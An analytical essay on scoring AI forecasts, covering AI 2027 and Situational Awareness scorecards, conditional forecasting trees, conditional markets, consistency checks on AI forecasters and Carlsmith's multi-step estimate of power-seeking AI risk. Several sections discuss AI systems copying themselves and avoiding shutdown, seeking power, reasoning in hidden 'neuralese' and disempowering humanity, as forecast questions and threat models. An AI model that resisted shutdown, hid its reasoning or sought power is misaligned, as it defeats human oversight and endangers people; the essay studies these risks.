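The three results from February come from the same evidence. AI Futures Project explains that seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule, so counting every prediction equally gives computing almost half the weight. If those seven were exactly on pace, the other eight must have averaged about 53% for the overall mean to be 75%. The team reasonably prefers the average across categories, which gives a lower score, because it thinks computing power is a weaker indicator of the pace of AI progress than the other measures.

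In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) dropped the predictions about test scores for mid-2025 and computing for late 2025, so the rise from 65% reflects a different list of predictions as well as faster progress. The choice matters less for dates than the percentages suggest. At 75% of the scenario's pace, AI would be able to take over programming at the leading company in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

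A grader who counted hits would get a different picture again:

| Component | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading AI company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

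Only the revenue prediction was a hit. The company valuation reached the predicted level four months late, which counts as a miss in a hit rate, just as if it had never happened. The SWE-bench prediction is harder to judge because the actual score was 88% of the predicted score, but the gain from the starting score of 72% was only about a fifth of the predicted gain.

Sometimes it isn't clear what the prediction was. The evaluation group METR measures the length of programming task that an AI system can complete 80% of the time. Progress on this measure was 104% as fast as in a typical run of the team's forecasting model, but 66% as fast as in the curve the team published, which contained an error. Grading the published curve is fairer, because it was the only one a reader saw in April 2025. The model run is better evidence of what the team's assumptions implied.

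Splitting the qualitative predictions also shows that some of the successes are doubtful. In the story, an AI model could substantially help terrorists design biological weapons. The team judged this on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their risk ratings. In a reply to AI Futures Project, a reader objected that the companies had raised them as a precaution. Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule out the need for stronger safeguards, and the studies behind the ratings mostly tested whether AI helps novices. The companies' reaction and the model's real usefulness to a terrorist are separate components, and the evidence for the first is much stronger.

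The smaller lead makes the hopeful ending less likely, because in that ending the leading company slows down to make its AI safe. A company nine months ahead has time to do this, but one a month ahead may not.

### Fourteen of 53, or 27 of 31

An independent tracker counted 27 successes among 53 predictions from *AI 2027*: 14 confirmed, three ahead of schedule and ten on track. Of the rest, four were behind schedule, 13 were "emerging" and nine were not yet testable. The success rate is 51% if all 27 count as successes, but 26% if only the confirmed predictions do.

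| What counts as a success | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | All 53 | 26% |
| Confirmed, ahead or on track | All 53 | 51% |
| Confirmed, ahead or on track | The 44 that are testable | 61% |
| Confirmed, ahead or on track | The 31 that are testable and not "emerging" | 87% |

An admirer can accurately write that 87% of the predictions with a clear status are going well, and a critic that only 26% have come true, but both figures are misleading. The 87% includes predictions rated "on track", but that rating is itself a forecast and shouldn't count as a success until the deadline. The 26% treats predictions that are not yet due as failures.

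No version of the number covers superintelligence or a takeover, which come later in the story.

More recent evidence covers a later link in the chain. In February the team thought AI was speeding up AI research less than in the story. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the speed-up was larger than in the story. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. The team calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, a level the story didn't reach until five months later. In the most aggressive version of their model three months before the update, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4%.

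This speed-up is the most informative success in the scenario so far, because the rapid advances of 2027 depend on it. The estimate has a wide margin of error, since METR would not have been surprised by any total speed-up from 1.3 to 3. Still, Lifland and colleagues now all expect AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Readers have good reason to consider that step more likely than before. But the speed-up is not evidence that such an AI would have dangerous goals, or that it would succeed in taking over if it did.

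In the story, China brings its AI companies together under state direction in mid-2026. This had not happened by the August grading, which counts against the predicted race between the two countries. The worse ending partly depends on that race.

### Rival scorecards for "Situational Awareness"

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that predicted AGI by 2027 and a contest between the United States and China to control it. Readers have graded it at least three times. An audit in June 2025 found his figures for the growth of computing power and algorithms roughly right. In March 2026 another reader had the AI model Claude check the essay's main claims. A third scorecard, from mid-2026, gives one verdict on each of eight claims.

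| Claim | Verdict in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Models outperform college graduates at office work by 2025 or 2026 | On track |
| Computing power and algorithms each improve about threefold a year | On track |
| Investment grows towards a trillion dollars | On track, and faster than predicted |
| Open models fade, leaving American companies with a lasting lead | Wrong |
| AI can do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Open |
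| The US government starts its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open |
| AI rapidly improves itself between 2027 and 2029 | Too early |
| Superintelligence gives one side a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

Four of the eight claims have a verdict, and three of those four are on track. All three are about the growth of AI's inputs and abilities, and the four unsettled claims are about what that growth will lead to.

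The claim about open models has two parts, that open models would fade and that American companies would have a lasting lead. Open models have not faded, since the best Chinese ones were three to six months behind the leading American models at a fraction of the price. A critic of the scorecard argued that open models were still far behind the leading ones, and that investment in the leading companies showed that investors believed in a lasting lead. The grader agreed that the two claims are different and that only the first is clearly wrong. He defended the single verdict by arguing that Aschenbrenner's policy advice, to guard AI models like military secrets, depends on both claims.

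The graders also disagree about Aschenbrenner's worst mistake. In March the reader who used Claude named revenue, because Aschenbrenner had predicted an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026 and the most generous estimate was $60 billion. Someone objected that the prediction was off by less than a factor of two, with months still to go. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion by July. The March verdict was premature whether the prediction was about the industry or a single company. It came true almost exactly on time if it was about the industry, but it was too optimistic if it was about a single company, since Anthropic was at about $65 billion in September.

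A scorecard can be accurate about every claim it lists and still omit the one most important to the argument. None of the eight verdicts directly covers the arms race with China, which one reader considered the crux of the essay. That reader saw little sign of a race, because Chinese companies mostly learned from American models and had not produced a competitive chip. Others thought that Chinese companies had become much more competitive but that their government was not making a serious effort.

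### Sceptical forecasts

The same tests apply to predictions by people who expect less from AI. *AI in 2026*, from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, predicted a year of delays for data centers and AGI, along with rising use of AI.

| Component | How obvious it was | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| More people and businesses use AI | Very | True |
| Many data centers fall behind schedule | Somewhat | Supported by dozens of blocked or delayed projects, though these may not be typical |
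| AGI moves further away | Debatable; several forecasters had just moved their dates later | The *AI 2027* team moved its dates earlier, twice |

This forecast would score 50% if the data centers got half credit. The first component adds almost nothing to what readers already knew. On the most important component, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the November update moved it earlier again. These dates are one team's judgment, but they rest partly on measurements anyone can examine.

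The news site Semafor predicted that AI would be a major topic in the 2026 midterms, that some Democrats would campaign against data centers, and that those candidates would raise money but win fewer votes. The State of AI forecast had the same obvious half but nearly the opposite conclusion. In October, before the elections, a grader using half credit would have given both forecasts a partial. Some critics of data centers had already won primaries, which was some evidence against Semafor's forecast, but a single grade for each forecast would have hidden it.

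State of AI Report has made sceptical forecasts of its own. Five of them said roughly that things would stay as they were:

- self-driving cars would mostly remain at the research stage (hit)
- NVIDIA would not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm (hit)
- governments would agree to little beyond voluntary commitments (hit)
- NVIDIA's rivals would fail to dent its position (hit)
- deep learning would continue to dominate (partial).

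Another three were predictions that something would shrink or collapse. The prediction that a major corporate AI lab would close was scored as a partial. The predictions that a prominent chip start-up would fail and that investment in humanoid robots would fall were both scored as misses, and the investment more than doubled, from $1.4 billion to $3 billion.

Eight forecasts are too few to prove much, and another reader might sort them differently. But the pattern is consistent with most forecasts of no change having high baselines. A sceptic can get an excellent hit rate by making such forecasts. The forecasts of decline are a better test of whether the sceptic understands AI.

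### Did most people expect too little?

Benjamin Todd, who argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, compared several groups' forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they predicted for six months ahead tended to take between six and 18 months.

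| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (difficult programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
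| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were well above most other people's, so the typical forecaster missed by even more.

Mathematics produced the biggest surprise. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million reward, in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027, so anyone who predicted a solution scores 3.8 bits. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few who expected such progress. He made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

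AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to show the opposite. By August 2026 it had settled five predictions and found only one correct, the one about the Olympiad gold medal. The four misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.

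The two results are compatible because they cover different people. The ledger collects the "loudest" predictions, many of them from company leaders, whom Todd also found too optimistic. It leaves out seven predictions that are still open. The most aggressive predictions tend to have the earliest deadlines, so they fail first. The ledger's hit rate may well rise as later deadlines pass.

The quantities in Todd's table all depend on the pace of AI progress, which limits the comparison because the table shows something closer to one large surprise than five separate ones. The result also varies with the period and the measure. In the survey from the start of 2025, forecasters were almost exactly right about FrontierMath and expected too much on SWE-bench Verified. Todd thinks many people, including him, were unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and chose forecasts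 halfway between the old trend and the new one.

Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic growth or employment. Someone who predicted in early 2025 that the economy would change little because AI progress would stall was right about the economy. But progress didn't stall, so the explanation earns no credit.

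## Can later steps be tested before the earlier ones happen?

No one can yet grade *AI 2027*'s predictions about a takeover, because the events that would lead to one haven't happened. But forecasters can already estimate how likely a later step would be if an earlier one occurred. These estimates show whether a forecaster thinks the steps are connected, whether the forecaster's probabilities are consistent, and how much an early prediction coming true should change the forecaster's mind. It is harder to find out whether the estimates are accurate.

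### Asking the question both ways

A conditional pair asks how likely B is if A happens, P(B|A), and how likely B is if A doesn't happen, P(B|not A). Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that Congress will license large AI models if there is a major cyberattack, and also a 60% chance if there isn't. The forecaster then expects an attack to make no difference to licensing, which the first answer alone wouldn't show.

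The answers must also fit the plain probabilities:

P(B) = P(A) × P(B|A) + P(not A) × P(B|not A).

Suppose four forecasters all give the attack a 25% chance and licensing a 20% chance.

| Forecaster's view of the attack | Licensing after an attack | Licensing without an attack | Both happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| It makes no difference | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| It makes licensing more likely | 50% | 10% | 12.5% |
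| Licensing can't pass without it | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| It makes licensing less likely | 5% | 25% | 1.3% |

Their separate forecasts for the attack and for licensing are identical, but their probabilities for the compound prediction differ by a factor of 16. If the attack happens, one of them should become four times as confident in licensing, which is the largest increase possible when the attack had a 25% chance, and another shouldn't change their licensing forecast. A forecaster who has written down the pair can't decide afterwards that the attack supported the rest of the prediction.

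### Building a tree of early events

The Forecasting Research Institute used conditional questions to look for early signs of an AI catastrophe. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), it interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and related risks for about an hour each. Each person estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction (a population below 5,000) by 2100. They then proposed events, often for 2030, 2050 and 2070, that would change this estimate and had at least a 10% chance of happening, in some cases assuming that an earlier event had happened.

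A separate team turned the proposals into 75 questions with exact conditions. For example, one expert worried that AI would deprive many people of control over their own lives. The question based on this concern lists several ways it could happen by 2030, such as AI systems keeping 5% of a democracy's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions. The researchers used these forecasters' answers and rankings by colleagues who knew the experts' views to choose questions for a longer survey.

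In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ranked questions by how much uncertainty about extinction the answer should remove. A person's uncertainty is the surprisal they expect when they learn whether the event happens. In the paper's example, Alice gives an AI catastrophe a 20% chance, so her uncertainty is 0.722 bits. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will fall to 15.7%. Learning the answer will leave her with 0.707 bits of uncertainty on average, so the question removes about 2% of it. By the study's standards, this is a fairly informative question.

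The measure accounts for both how much a forecaster's mind would change and how likely that change is, so an event that would cause panic but almost certainly won't happen gets a low score. The table shows results for eight superforecasters, who gave extinction an average probability of 0.25%, and 11 experts, who gave it 16.8%. Only four to six of the experts answered each question.

| Early event | Superforecasters: chance of the event | Superforecasters: risk multiplied by | Superforecasters: uncertainty removed | Experts: uncertainty removed |
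|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people by 2050, and the response doesn't reduce the risk | 6% | 23 | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI denies many people access to money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or work by 2030 | 16% | 13 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 33% | 2.5 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI that seeks power by 2050 | 38% | 2.4 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
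| By 2030, experts expect cheap, extinction-level pathogens to become possible | 39% | 1.9 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| AI investment is high but safety is poor in 2070 | 38% | 1.3 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AGI that passes tests of alignment exists by 2070 | 34% | 0.8 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The event in the last row can happen either because developers built an AGI that fails the tests or because nobody built an AGI at all. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters were thinking of a world without AGI, which would explain why the event made them less worried.

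The ranking is fragile. The factor of 13 in the second row comes almost entirely from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Without that person, the average factor would be about 1, and the question would remove about 0.5% of the uncertainty. No difference between individual questions was statistically significant. The evidence that the interviews helped is stronger, since the questions for 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular questions for the same period on forecasting sites.

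Seven superforecasters also judged all 16 combinations of four leading events. If all four happened, their average estimate of the risk would rise from 0.94% to about 10%, a factor of 10.7. The starting figure is higher than before because two people had raised their estimates. Multiplying the four separate factors from the table would raise a risk of 0.25% to about 340%, which is impossible. Outliers explain part of the discrepancy, but the events also provide overlapping evidence. Someone who has seen AI kill a million people learns less from seeing a developer shut down a dangerous model. Researchers therefore have to ask about the combination to estimate the effect of several events together.

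### Why the two camps stayed apart

The Institute also tried to find early events that could settle the disagreement over AI risk. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people who were concerned about an AI catastrophe and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

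The question expected to reduce the forecasters' disagreement most was whether METR or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of forecasters from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of the event | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance of the event | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not |
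|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Leading alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The US requires testing before AI systems are released | 80% | 21% / 21% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

These are group medians, so the figures in a row may come from different people. The researchers asked only for the risk if each event happened, and used the unconditional probabilities to calculate the risk if it didn't.

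The sceptics' low estimates limit how far they can expect to move. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently think they are more than 10% likely to raise that estimate to 1% later. Each group also said it would learn a lot if people like themselves changed their minds, meaning alignment researchers for the concerned group and superforecasters for the sceptics. If the alignment researchers became less worried, the two groups would end up closer together. But if the researchers didn't change their minds, the concerned group would become more worried, so the expected effect of learning the researchers' views was to widen the gap on average.

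*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests another way to use such disagreements, in which one person takes the steps in another's argument and assigns their own probabilities to them. This shows whether they disagree about the probabilities or would have chosen different steps.

### What has happened since

Most of the questions in both studies are due in 2030 or later, but there is already evidence on a few. One of the 33 short-term events in the disagreement study was AI solving new mathematical problems. The concerned group gave this a 10% chance of happening by 2030, and the sceptics gave it 20%. The AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem announced in September 2026 fits that description, but whether it formally settles the question depends on the question's detailed conditions.

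This success was surprising on both groups' forecasts, by 3.3 bits for the concerned group and 2.3 bits for the sceptics. But it should hardly affect their views on catastrophe, judging by their conditional estimates. The concerned group's median probability of catastrophe was 20% if AI solved such problems and 24% if it didn't, while the sceptics' medians were 0.12% and 0.10%. Anyone who now cites the mathematics as evidence for the concerned group's main claim gives it more weight than that group did in advance.

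One of the 75 tree questions is due in 2026. The expert who inspired it proposed that AI systems would help develop other AI systems, which they now do. But the final question requires two of three other things: academic reviews written entirely by AI, commercial apps written entirely by AI, and a survey in which most leading mechanical engineering researchers say they couldn't do their current work without AI. The question could therefore fail even though the event the expert proposed has happened.

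McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying the participants again once the answers are known, to see whether they change their minds by as much as they had predicted. This would test how well they know their own reasoning, but not whether the new estimate was correct.

### Conditional pairs and markets

Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) is a public series of questions based on the study. It includes the extinction question, four early events, and a conditional pair for each event. Once an event has happened or failed to happen, one half of its pair is void and the other can still count.

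Conditional markets do the same with money. A trader might pay 20 cents for a share that pays $1 if Congress licenses AI models after a cyberattack. If there is no attack, the trader gets the 20 cents back. The trader can therefore gain or lose only if the attack happens, so a fair price is P(B|A), the probability of licensing given an attack.

Few people have a reason to correct the price when the condition is unlikely. Suppose the attack has a 2% chance of happening this year, and a trader knows that the share should cost 40 cents instead of 20. Spending $100 buys 500 shares, which would be worth $200 on average after an attack. But the chance of making that $100 profit is only 2%, so the expected gain is $2. A savings account paying 4% would earn twice as much. Prices are therefore least reliable for what would follow an unlikely event, which is often what readers of a risk narrative most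 want to know.

In the early 2000s, the economist Robin Hanson proposed combinatorial markets, which let people bet on any combination of events. Twenty yes-or-no events have more than a million combinations, too many for each to attract its own traders. Hanson's solution was an automated market maker that holds a probability for every combination and accepts bets on any of them, so a trader doesn't have to find someone to take the other side. It pays traders according to the log score.

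Suppose the market probability is 30% for an attack and 20% for licensing to follow if an attack happens. A trader raises the second figure to 40%.

| Outcome | Old probability | New probability | Trader's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack and licensing | 6% | 12% | +$69 |
| Attack but no licensing | 24% | 18% | −$29 |
| No attack | 70% | 70% | $0 |

The size of the payments depends on how much the market's sponsor is willing to risk. The payments follow the same rule as credit relative to a baseline, with the market's old estimate as the baseline. The bet also leaves the probability of an attack at 30%, so someone who knows about Congress but not about hackers can correct only the estimate about Congress.

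Unlikely conditions remain a problem even with a market maker. If the trader is right, the expected gain is about $3 when the attack has a 30% chance, but only 21 cents when it has a 2% chance. A sponsor could offer larger payments but would risk larger losses. Calculating consistent prices also becomes impractical as the number of connected events grows, unless the designers limit which events can directly affect one another.

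### Correlation and cause

A conditional probability can be accurate and still mislead someone who wants to know what A would cause. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI turns out to be very dangerous. Congress is more likely to pass a safety law in that case, and the law halves the risk of catastrophe however dangerous AI is.

| | Chance that the law passes | Risk without the law | Risk with the law |
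|---|---|---|---|
| Very dangerous AI (20%) | 70% | 10% | 5% |
| Less dangerous AI (80%) | 20% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Overall | 30% | 1.8% | 2.6% |

Overall, catastrophe is more likely if the law passes, because its passage is a sign that AI is dangerous. A politician who read the bottom row as the effect of the law would vote against a measure that halves the risk. A market would produce the same misleading comparison even if every trader were perfectly informed.

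Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most of their participants answered this way, considering everything an event would reveal about the world. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees*, a summary of the tree study, asked why the experts thought a warning shot (an early, alarming failure of an AI system) would make extinction more likely. Such a failure might show that AI is dangerous, but it might also frighten governments into acting. The concerned participants in the disagreement study were similarly divided over whether evidence that AI can copy itself should make them more or less worried.

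People may also picture different events when they read the same condition. If the condition is that an AI resists being shut down, a worried forecaster may imagine an AI defying a government, while a sceptic may imagine a harmless incident that technically counts. Their conditional estimates then differ partly because they are answering different questions.

Correlation is enough to score a prediction that A and B will both happen. A prediction that A will cause B needs a question that holds other things fixed, such as how likely catastrophe is with and without the law if AI proves very dangerous. Comparing the risks within a single row of the table gives the law's true effect.

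### Scoring people on each other's judgments

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes reciprocal scoring for forecasts that can't be checked for decades, if at all. Organisers randomly divide accurate forecasters into teams, and each team predicts another team's median forecast. The teams can learn their scores within days, even if the question is about 2050. Organisers can also score an estimate of P(B|A) when A never happens, which an ordinary scoring rule can't do.

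One objection is that this rewards agreement with the other team. Suppose a forecaster has found good evidence that a risk is 10%, but expects the other team to say 1%. The forecaster can then expect a better score by reporting 1%. The evidence helps their score only if the other team is likely to find it too.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters might collude or make lazy guesses, and they want rules under which the best strategy is to study the question and predict what other careful forecasters will conclude. Such rules could prevent laziness, but they don't help someone who is right when everyone else is wrong. Karger and colleagues describe reciprocal scores as a "silver standard" and would trust them only where they reduce noise or bias, or help to predict real outcomes. They also recommend asking forecasters to predict the event itself as well as the other team's answer.

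In the disagreement study, both groups could summarise the other's arguments well. A sceptic who correctly predicted the concerned group's 20% and a concerned participant who correctly predicted the sceptics' 0.12% would both get excellent scores, but nobody would learn more about the risk. Reciprocal scoring is better for identifying careful forecasters within a group than for deciding which group is right.

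### Do an AI forecaster's numbers fit together?

Researchers can check whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent without waiting for any event. When McCaslin and colleagues collected conditional forecasts, their survey software checked for violations of the conjunction rule. For example, someone who gives an early event a 20% chance, and extinction after that event a 10% chance, has implied a 2% chance of both, so they can't consistently give extinction only a 1% chance overall. Even these experienced forecasters often made this mistake at first, and the software prompted them to revise their answers.

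Researchers can run the same kind of check on AI forecasters thousands of times. Suppose a model answers four questions in separate conversations, giving a 40% chance to A, 30% to B, 20% to "A and B", and 70% to B if A happens. These answers satisfy the conjunction rule, since 20% is below both 40% and 30%. But by the chain rule, "A and B" should be 0.40 × 0.70, or 28%.

If bets were offered at the model's probabilities, someone could make a guaranteed profit from the gap. The table shows the gains in cents.

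| Bet against the model | A and B | A but not B | Not A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy one share of "A and B" for 20 cents | +80 | −20 | −20 |
| Sell one share of "B if A" for 70 cents, with a refund if A fails | −30 | +70 | 0 |
| Sell 0.7 of a share of "A" for 28 cents | −42 | −42 | +28 |
| Total | +8 | +8 | +8 |

The profit is 8 cents whatever happens, which is the gap between 28% and 20%. Daniel Paleka and colleagues used this idea in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025) to measure how inconsistent a model's forecasts are. Their system generates related questions automatically. Models with more consistent answers also tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known, which makes consistency a useful early sign of accuracy.

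Passing this check is far from proof that a model forecasts well, however. A model that gives every event a 50% chance and treats all events as independent will pass, with 25% for "A and B" and 50% for B if A happens, even though its forecasts use no information about the world. A model can also pass by calculating one answer from the others, so testers should ask each question separately.

In OptimismBench (2026), the models that never broke the conjunction rule in English still failed other consistency tests. An automated checker for compound claims therefore needs several kinds of test, including a test of the chain rule.

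Automation could also make conditional trees much less work to build. The original study required 24 interviews and a team of question writers. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 varied forecasting questions and determine the answers several months later. *Paper-to-Forecast* (Hillebrandt, 2026) describes a system that turns research papers into forecasting questions, splits the questions into components, and reconciles estimates made by different methods.

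A similar system could take a published AI scenario, estimate the probability of each step given the earlier ones, multiply these probabilities, and compare the result with a direct estimate for the whole scenario. A large gap would show that at least one estimate was wrong, but not which one. A vivid story may have inflated the direct estimate, or the estimates for the separate steps may be too low.

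## Does multiplying the steps make a risk argument look weaker than it is?

Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's steps can give a very small number even when each step sounds fairly likely. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith multiplied six steps and put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Gary Marcus multiplied eight and got about 4 in 100 billion. Critics say this method tends to make the answer too low. Its defenders reply that this happens only when a step or a number is wrong.

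### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand what they could gain from having power over people. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". Every premise is about what happens by 2070, and each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

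| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of those in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
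| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith knew the objections to this kind of calculation and tried to allow for them. He rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also said he would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six original premises. When he used low and high estimates for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his best guess varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

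In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new numbers for the premises. Raising the first five premises by at most 12 points each, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, gives 10.4%. Two people can therefore differ by a factor of two on the risk while nearly agreeing on every premise.

One reader, commenting on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, objected that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen, which the reader thought was far too confident. This is a useful check, though it doesn't show which premise is wrong. Someone who accepts all six numbers but would never say "95% safe" when asked directly has two conflicting estimates, and at least one of them has to change.

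### Marcus's eight longshots

Marcus describes *AI 2027* as "a house of improbable longshots". He supposes that the story needs eight conditions and gives each a 5% chance, which he considers very generous. Assuming for simplicity that they are independent, he puts the chance of all eight at 0.05⁸, or about one in 26 billion. He doesn't list the eight, but the conditions he mentions include making AI reliable, inventing "neuralese" (a way for models to reason without putting their thoughts into words), particular political choices, and people not fighting back.

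Assuming that the conditions are independent greatly lowers their combined probability. A company that had made its AI reliable enough to do research would be more likely to invent a new way for models to reason. Suppose the first condition has a 5% chance, and each of the other seven has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The combined probability is then 0.04%, ten million times Marcus's figure. If the first condition guaranteed the rest, the combined probability would be 5%.

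Marcus also treats a late step and a failed step alike. He writes that if one longshot doesn't arrive on time, the whole timeline moves back, and that if any single step doesn't happen, the whole scenario fails. A delay makes the dates wrong, but the same ending could still come later. His tiny number is defensible for the exact story on its exact schedule, but it is a poor guide to the chance that AI takes control in some other way or some other year. Marcus himself doesn't rule out AGI within ten years.

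### The three charges

Yudkowsky first called this way of arguing the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", because people use the warning against detailed stories to make an ordinary event look improbable. He later renamed it the "multiple stage fallacy". He has three objections to it.

People often judge a late step without assuming that the earlier ones have happened. In an example from an online discussion, a jar holds 100 jelly beans, which are all red, all green or all blue, with equal chances. The probability of drawing 100 blue beans is one in three, because after the first blue bean the rest are certain. Someone who fails to update after the first bean multiplies 100 thirds together and gets a number with 47 zeros after the decimal point. Yudkowsky adds that knowing to update isn't enough, because people change their minds less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see one.

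Multiplying the steps can make a risk look too small because people avoid giving any step a high probability. When Trump had two stages left, the prediction markets' 74% implied something like 90% for one and 80% for the other. Yudkowsky notes that those figures would have sounded overconfident without a market to support them. The problem gets worse with more steps. If a claim with a true probability of 90% is divided into 24 equally likely steps, each step needs a probability of 99.6%. A cautious person who gives each step 95% ends up with 29%. A sceptic who wants a low number also has a reason to keep adding steps.

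If an outcome can happen without one of the listed steps, multiplying the steps gives the probability of only one route to it, and the outcome's total probability must be at least that high.

Carlsmith's chain of premises shows how much each criticism could matter. The new premise probabilities in the table are invented, but the two percentage points added for other routes are the top of the range he allows.

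| Change to Carlsmith's chain | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| More updating: damage over $1 trillion rises from 65% to 80%, and disempowerment from 40% to 60% | 9.5% |
| Higher probabilities for the safest premises: incentives rise from 80% to 95%, and "this is a catastrophe" from 95% to 99% | 6.4% |
| Two points added for other routes | 7.1% |
| All of these changes | 13.7% |

Reluctance to give high probabilities can't explain much here, because the result would be only 6.8% even if those two safest premises were certain. The updating matters more, but it can also lower the estimate. A trillion dollars of damage might frighten governments into shutting the systems down. If that cut the chance of disempowerment from 40% to 20%, the risk would fall to 2.6%. Carlsmith allowed for a similar reaction when he left a 35% chance that the trillion-dollar damage never happens, since he expected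 earlier, smaller failures to serve as warnings.

### Listing what has to go right

Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, objected to the form of Carlsmith's argument. Carlsmith lists things that must all happen for a catastrophe, while Soares thought it might be more natural to list the ways one could happen. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* describes this objection and adds a similar one. Carlsmith asks whether a catastrophe will happen by a certain date, rather than whether humanity will reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. The reviewer thinks this choice may lead Carlsmith and his readers to underestimate the risk.

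Suppose lasting safety requires researchers to find a way to align powerful AI, every leading developer to use it, the method to keep working as systems improve, and nobody to steal a model and remove its safeguards. If each has an 80% chance given that the earlier ones hold, the chance of lasting safety is only 41%. Cautious probabilities for each step make whichever outcome is split into steps look unlikely, which is catastrophe in Carlsmith's chain and safety in this one.

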